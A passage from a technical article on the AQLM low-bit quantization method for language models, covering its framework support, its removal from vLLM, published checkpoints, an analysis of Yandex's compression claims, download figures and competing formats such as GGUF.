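| SpQR | 3 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| HIGGS | 2, 4 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPTQ | 2, 3, 4, 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AWQ | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

AQLM runs on more kinds of processor than SpQR or HIGGS, but it does not run on AMD or Mac GPUs. GPTQ runs on all five kinds of processor.

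The full list of 21 methods omits QuIP#, although QuIP# was about as accurate as AQLM and generated text faster in its developers' tests. It also omits QTIP, which outperformed both. Inclusion is therefore a poor guide to a method's quality. It depends at least partly on whether someone writes the loader and gets it accepted, as one of the paper's authors did for AQLM.

In its version 5.10.1 guide to choosing between the 21 methods, Hugging Face suggests GPTQ or AWQ to users who want good accuracy at 4 bits and can calibrate in advance. It lists AQLM, SpQR, HIGGS and VPTQ under "Research". It suggests these to people who need fewer than 4 bits, are doing research, or have a lot of computing power for quantizing, and advises reading the papers before using them in production.

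The point about computing power applies only to people who make AQLM checkpoints, and not to HIGGS. The near-random score of the 70B HIGGS model in Hugging Face's benchmark is still a good reason for caution. The classification is also a judgement about which methods are common and ready for production, and the guide contains no usage figures to support it.

Later releases do not seem to have changed the list. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a general quantization clean-up in version 5.21.0, released on October 26, 2026, but no removal of any quantization method among that version's breaking changes. Version 5.22.0, released three days later, made it possible to train adapters on models with 8-bit floating-point weights. Version 5.22.2, a patch released on November 6, contained only security and distributed-computing fixes, according to Releasebot's *Hugging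 Face Release Notes* (2026).

### AQLM in vLLM, and its removal

vLLM is built for servers that answer many users at once. Its developers compiled two AQLM routines into the program, one to multiply by the compressed weights directly and one to expand them first. The settings were the same as in Transformers. A comment in the code of vLLM 0.9.0 warned that groups spanning several rows of a matrix were untested and probably would not work, but the usual AQLM schemes do not need them.

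vLLM's *Supported Hardware* table listed AQLM as working on every NVIDIA GPU generation from Volta (2017) to Hopper (2022), but on no hardware from AMD, Intel or Google. AWQ did not run on Volta but did run on Intel GPUs and on Intel and AMD CPUs.

vLLM 0.9.0 still supported AQLM. On August 14, 2025, a vLLM maintainer with the username mgoin proposed deleting it to make the code less complex. "We loved AQLM, but it did not see much usage," wrote mgoin (2025). Another developer, Wentao Ye, approved the change, and it was merged on August 16. The only other participants in the discussion were automated reviewers. *Remove AQLM* deleted 1,534 lines across 16 files and added none. The deleted code included the GPU kernels, the tests and a 345-line benchmark script. Version 0.10.1 included the change, with advice in the release notes to switch to another quantization method. Anyone who still wants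 to serve an AQLM model with vLLM's built-in support has to stay on an older version, which doesn't support newer models.

The proposal gave no figures for AQLM's use, but a later one gives some idea of what the maintainers consider low. By April 2026 mgoin was proposing that vLLM remove two much better-known options, bitsandbytes and GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. mgoin's personal estimates of their shares of use were roughly 0.5% and 0.1%.

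AQLM's low use in vLLM is only weak evidence about its use elsewhere. AQLM was designed for people with one consumer GPU, and vLLM is not the obvious program for them. According to the same proposal, users often find GGUF models faster in llama.cpp, because vLLM was built with different priorities from a program that serves one person on a consumer card. A company running a server usually has data-centre GPUs, where AQLM's memory savings matter less and where it was slower than 16-bit weights in the published tests. AQLM's long calibration probably also discouraged use.

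The lack of objections is more informative. When the GGUF proposal appeared, vLLM-Omni's developers (2026) responded with a detailed plan to keep the format. Their project extends vLLM to other kinds of model, including image generators, and its features for consumer GPUs relied on GGUF files that other people had published. If any project depended on AQLM in vLLM to the same extent, its developers did not object during the two days the AQLM proposal was open. That was a short time, though, compared with the two weeks allowed for comments on the GGUF proposal.

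AQLM was one of many methods that vLLM dropped. According to the commit page, Robert Shaw, an engineer at Red Hat, worked on a change called "Deprecate Long Tail of Schemes". vLLM then marked 14 more methods as deprecated, meaning that users should expect to lose them. By version 0.16.0, vLLM no longer had separate modules for eight of these. The 14 included FP-Quant, a newer 4-bit method from ISTA that vLLM had added only after dropping AQLM.

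Outside developers can still add a method to vLLM as a plugin, without changing the main program. The vLLM project now provides GGUF support through a plugin. AQLM could be added the same way, but the plugin's developers would have to keep the kernels working with each new version of vLLM.

### Why GPTQ and AWQ stayed

vLLM kept both GPTQ and AWQ when it dropped AQLM. Neither of the main formats was among the 14 deprecated methods, though two specialised versions of GPTQ were. In 2026, vLLM's *Quantization* page still listed both formats, with support for Intel GPUs and ordinary processors as well as NVIDIA cards.

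GPTQ and AWQ have more users than AQLM and are also easier to maintain. Both store weights as low-bit integers with scales, so they can share kernels. vLLM's Marlin kernels handle GPTQ and AWQ as well as 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. Work on Marlin benefits users of all these formats, and removing one format would save little work, whereas the AQLM kernels were useful only for AQLM.

The simpler formats have also outlasted the programs first used to create them. The Transformers developers tested GPTQ with the AutoGPTQ package in early 2024 and had moved to GPTQModel by 2026. AutoAWQ, which made many AWQ checkpoints, is no longer actively maintained, according to an automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *A bit of frustration with Quantization*. The answer recommends LLM Compressor instead. vLLM still lists AutoAWQ among its supported formats because loading the files does not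 require the program that made them. The team that invented AQLM also supplies its quantizing code and the kernels that Transformers uses, so someone else would have to take over both if that team stopped work.

SGLang, another serving engine, is moving further towards shared kernels. LMSYS's July 2026 post, *Toward a Cleaner Quantization Stack in SGLang*, describes a redesign that separates the code for reading each checkpoint format from the kernels, so that several formats can use the same kernel. The formats it names include AWQ and GPTQ but not AQLM. However, its list of approaches to evaluate includes vector quantization, the family of methods to which AQLM belongs, and combining sparse and low-bit weights, as SpQR does. LMSYS has more definite plans to widen support for 8-bit and 4-bit formats, including the 4-bit floating-point formats NVFP4 and MXFP4.

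## Published models and their use on local hardware

Most AQLM users depend on checkpoints that others have made. The main supplier has been ISTA-DASLab, Dan Alistarh's research group at ISTA, which publishes its checkpoints on the Hugging Face Hub.

The *AQLM* repository lists 47 checkpoints, 28 of them with PV-Tuning. The list covers Meta's Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. The listed sizes range from 0.8 GB for Llama 3.2 1B to 31.9 GB for Command-R+.

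The newest of these models, Llama 3.2, dates from September 2024. The last release in the repository's news, from April 2025, was an improved 1-bit version of Llama 2 7B, which was nearly two years old by then. The 1-bit version takes up 1.34 GB and has a perplexity of 7.85, slightly better than that of the early version of QuIP# at 2 bits. This is an impressive research result, but few people would have wanted the model in 2025.

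### A 70B model on a 24 GB card

AQLM's most attractive use was running a 70B model on a single consumer GPU. Malinovskii wrote in a 2024 guest post, *The Evolution of Extreme LLM Compression*, that running Llama 3 70B on an RTX 3090 was "already a reality". The model fits in the card's memory, but with little to spare.

Hugging Face gives file sizes in gigabytes (GB) of a billion bytes, while a "24 GB" graphics card has 24 gibibytes (GiB), or about 25.8 GB. The four weight files of ISTA-DASLab's *Llama-2-70b-AQLM-2Bit-1x16-hf* add up to 18.8 GB. The five files of ISTA-DASLab's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-AQLM-PV-2Bit-1x16* add up to 21.9 GB, although the *AQLM* repository lists that model at 18.8 GB too.

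The two models have transformer blocks of the same size, but Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has 128,256. For each token, the model stores one vector of 8,192 numbers in its input table and another in its output table, and AQLM leaves both tables at 16 bits. Together, the tables take up 1.05 GB in Llama 2 and 4.20 GB in Llama 3, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the files.

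The card also has to hold the attention cache. Both models have 80 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for 8 attention heads, with 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, each token of context therefore needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB.

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 18.8 GB | 21.9 GB |
| Memory left on the card | 7.0 GB | 3.8 GB |
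| Context that would fill it | 21,000 tokens | 11,700 tokens |
| Longest context the model supports | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Cache for the longest context | 1.3 GB | 43 GB |

The practical limits are lower, because temporary results, the GPU driver and often a desktop display also take up memory. Llama 2 70B still fits on this card with its full context. Llama 3.1 70B can use less than a tenth of its full context, which is enough for a conversation but not for a long document.

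Egiazarian and colleagues report about 14 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B in Transformers. That is roughly ten English words per second, faster than most people read. The same speed would be slow for a model that reasons at length before answering, since 10,000 tokens would take 12 minutes.

The developers also compressed Llama 3 70B further, to 13 GB, by using one 16-bit index for every 16 weights, or 1 bit per weight. This raises its perplexity from 4.57 to 8.67. The 2-bit version of Llama 3 8B has a perplexity of 6.99 and takes up only 4.1 GB, so it is the better choice for a 16 GB card.

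### Yandex's publicity claims

In a press release of July 23, 2024, Yandex (2024) said that AQLM and PV-Tuning together reduce model size "by up to 8 times while retaining 95% response quality". The trade press reported the claim, and CIO&Leader's *Yandex researchers develop new methods for compressing large language models* repeats the release almost word for word.

The theoretical eightfold reduction is 16 bits divided by 2. Actual files shrink less because they also contain codebooks and the parts of the model that AQLM does not quantize. The table uses the 1x16 g8 checkpoints.

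| Model | Size at 16 bits | AQLM checkpoint | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 138 GB | 18.8 GB | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 141 GB | 21.9 GB | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 GB | 4.1 GB | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5 GB | 2.4 GB | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 GB | 4.1 GB | 3.9 |

"Up to 8 times" is roughly right for Llama 2 70B but far too high for Llama 3.1 8B, where the two vocabulary tables make up about half of the compressed file.

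The 95% figure is harder to check. Yandex says the researchers assessed answer quality on WikiText-2 and C4, but these datasets are used to measure perplexity and contain no questions to answer. The release does not explain how to convert perplexity into a percentage. Dividing the original model's perplexity on WikiText-2 by that of the 2-bit PV-Tuning model gives 88% for Llama 2 7B, 89% for 13B and 83% for 70B.

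Accuracy on the five common-sense and school-science tests is closer to Yandex's number. With end-to-end fine-tuning, AQLM at about 2 bits kept 93% of the original accuracy for the 7B model, 95% for the 13B and 97% for the 70B.

For newer models, the developers' model cards give scores before and after compression. The table shows how much of the original score each checkpoint kept, based on ISTA-DASLab's cards for *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-AQLM-PV-2Bit-1x16-hf*, *Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-AQLM-2Bit-1x16* and its version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

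| Checkpoint | MMLU | ARC-challenge | ARC-easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PV-Tuning | 88% | 87% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 95% | 79% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, PV-Tuning | 95% | 88% | 95% | 96% |

The 95% figure is about right for a 70B model on MMLU but too high on ARC-challenge. These percentages also overstate how much performance the compressed models keep, because they include points that could come from random guessing. If only the part of the MMLU score above the 25% expected from guessing counts, Llama 3.1 8B keeps 81% and the 70B model keeps 93%. On GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help, the fine-tuned 2-bit Llama 2 7B kept 36% of its original score, and the 70B version kept 85%.

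Malinovskii preferred to express quality as "effective model size", the size that an unquantized Llama 2 model would need for the same perplexity. A 2-bit Llama 2 13B had an effective size of 3.7B with the first version of AQLM, 5.3B with QuIP# and 6.9B with PV-Tuning. Even with PV-Tuning, the model loses almost half of its effective size, which sounds much worse than a loss of 5%. The compressed 13B model still needs much less memory than an unquantized model of the same quality, about 4 GB compared with nearly 14 GB for a 6.9B model at 16 bits.

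Yandex's claims about hardware savings depend on which hardware is compared. The company says Llama 2 13B can run on one GPU instead of four, cutting equipment costs by up to 8 times. The unquantized model takes up 26 GB, so it needs four GPUs only if each has about 8 GB of memory, and two 24 GB GPUs would also be enough. Going from four GPUs to one is a fourfold reduction, not an eightfold one. Yandex also says compressed models run up to 4 times faster, which matches the AQLM paper's best result for a single layer on a CPU, compared with 32-bit weights.

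### Downloads from the Hugging Face Hub

An undated Hugging Face list, probably from mid-2024, has 57 models tagged "aqlm". Of the 30 on its first page, 15 came from ISTA-DASLab and two from BlackSamorez, the username of an AQLM co-author. Another eight were versions of DeepSeek Coder, a programming model, from an outside user, TechxGenus. The remaining five came from other accounts.

The most popular model was the 1x16 version of Llama 2 7B, with about 5,020 downloads in a month. The repository's loading example uses this model, so people trying out the instructions probably account for many of the downloads. The matching version of Llama 2 70B, which lets a 24 GB card run a much larger model, had 12 downloads.

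GPTQ was ahead of AQLM in downloads at the time, though not overwhelmingly. On a Hugging Face list of GPTQ models that also appears to date from 2024, three versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct had between 589 and 1,250 monthly downloads each, compared with 372 for the AQLM version. A GPTQ version of Llama 3 70B Instruct had 1,120.

AQLM's highest download figure for a large model came a little later, around autumn 2024, when Hugging Face showed 2,040 monthly downloads for the PV-Tuning version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. By about the end of the year, the ISTA-DASLab collection page showed 384, and in 2025 the model's own page showed 61. Interest in any checkpoint fades as newer models appear, but AQLM had few newer checkpoints to replace this one. That 2025 page also listed 105 quantized versions of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct across all formats, so users had many alternatives.

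Current models in the simpler formats are downloaded far more often. In 2026 Hugging Face counted 331,000 downloads for a GPTQ version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. A volunteer's GGUF conversion of a small model, Nanbeige4.1-3B, had 16,100 downloads there that year. These two examples do not establish each format's share of use, and neither uses AWQ.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated tests and servers that fetch a model every time they start can inflate the count, while someone who downloads a file once and runs it daily for a year adds only one download. ISTA-DASLab's *Llama-2-70b-AQLM-4Bit-2x16-hf* had 1,266 downloads in one month of 2024 but no description or likes. An outside user's AQLM version of miqu, another 70B model, had only 8 downloads but 28 likes, the most on the first page of the mid-2024 list.

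### GGUF and EXL2

Egiazarian and colleagues, who developed AQLM, thank LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for running models at home, for its "crowd wisdom" about consumer devices. The *AQLM* repository also links to aqlm-rs, a demo that runs a compressed model in a web browser using the computer's processor. Browsers usually limit such programs to about 4 GB of memory, which is too little for the 70B models.

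Home users already had other low-bit formats, such as EXL2, the format of ExLlamaV2, a program for NVIDIA cards. In a LocalLLaMA post that predates the AQLM paper, sophosympatheia (2023) described EXL2 as fast and explained that it gives some parts of a model more bits than others. A user can therefore choose an average number of bits per weight, such as 2.4, to suit the card.

The other was GGUF. In early 2024 someone asked the developer of llama.cpp's 2-bit formats whether they were based on AQLM. The developer replied in *What 2bit quantization approach are you using?* that they were not, and that AQLM had a slightly lower error at exactly 2 bits but llama.cpp's own format was already significantly better at 2.25 bits. The developer gave no measurements and was writing before PV-Tuning came out. The developer had decided against a long training run like AQLM's because llama.cpp's users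 "must be able to quantize their own models in a reasonable amount of time".

This difference probably mattered more than accuracy. Anyone can convert a new model to GGUF on the day it comes out, but an AQLM user has to wait for someone else to make the checkpoint. Quantizing a 70B model with AQLM takes 10 to 14 days, which would cost about $360 to $500 on an A100 rented at $1.50 an hour. Benjamin Marie, who writes the newsletter *The Kaitchup*, described how to quantize a 70B model to 4 and 2 bits for under $10 with Intel's AutoRound. The 2-bit version kept 88.3% of the original performance.

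AQLM developer BlackSamorez asked Intel in *Add support for AQLM* to include the method in its leaderboard of low-bit models. An Intel developer suggested a comparison with AutoRound, and the team then added two AQLM models.

By 2026 the *GGUF quantization guide* called GGUF the "de-facto default" for local users. Even people with expensive hardware turn to it when memory runs short. In *GLM 5 / Kimi k2.5 on 4 x RTX 6000 Pro*, a vLLM forum thread, a user with four workstation cards had slightly too little memory for the AWQ versions of two very large models. The user asked vLLM to support GGUF files of 2.8 to 3.6 bits per weight and did not mention AQLM, which was designed for a similar range.

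Many large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token, so the rest can sit in cheaper, slower system memory. *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, by aj9o9, includes a 2.18-bit version of a model with 320.6 billion parameters, of which 17.3 billion are active at a time. It runs on a 24 GB card with 64 GB of system memory. Its perplexity is 2.49 times the original's, a far larger rise than the 21% for Llama 2 70B with AQLM and PV-Tuning, although the models and test settings differ. Home users of such models no longer have to fit every weight onto the graphics card, the problem AQLM solved best.

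### Use in 2026

A few people outside the original team still work with AQLM. One of them, dbw6, used the project's own tools to compress Mixtral to 4 bits, with four 8-bit indices per group. The undated release, *Mixtral-8x7B-AQLM-4Bit-4x8-hf*, was on the Hub in 2026. It looks more like an experiment than a model for everyday use, because Mixtral dates from 2023 and AQLM has little advantage over simpler formats at 4 bits. Hugging Face appears to have automatically generated the page's command for serving the model with vLLM. The command will not work with current versions of vLLM, which no longer load AQLM.

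In a more ambitious project, the user aquaman164 applied the idea to a current model, *MiniMax-M3*, compressing the 427-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from 796 GiB to 130 GiB. The experts' weights, which make up 97% of the total, are stored as codebook indices at 1, 2 or 3 bits per weight, with more bits where errors would do more damage. The remaining layers are mostly at 4 bits. The model card calls the encoding "AQLM-style", but aquaman164 corrected errors with GPTQ's method, using a modified version of OneCompression, a quantization tool from Fujitsu.

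The compressed model runs on two RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards through standard vLLM with extra kernels. It generates about 7.3 tokens per second, with CUDA graphs switched off because of a bug. Perplexity rises by 5% on Japanese reasoning text and by 32% on a mixed multilingual sample. According to the model card, an earlier AutoRound version lost about as much quality at 3.2 bits as this one does at 2.4. The model's page showed 190 downloads in a month.

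That number is small but not unusual for 2-bit research models. brain-lab's *Llama-2-70b-QuIP-HARP-2Bit*, a 2026 checkpoint that builds on QuIP# and needs its own code to run, had 111.

Researchers also still use AQLM as a baseline. In *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compressed the large embedding tables of Google's Gemma 4 models by a factor of about 100 and tested AQLM's beam search as one of six existing approaches. On the official 4-bit release of the larger model, Gemma 4 E4B, beam search performed best of the six, keeping 82.8% of the model's performance, compared with 96.9% for their own method. On the 16-bit release, it kept only 46.7%, compared with 66.3% for product quantization, an older technique from vector search. Liu and colleagues used only AQLM's search step and measured plain distance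 between vectors, without AQLM's calibration on layer outputs.
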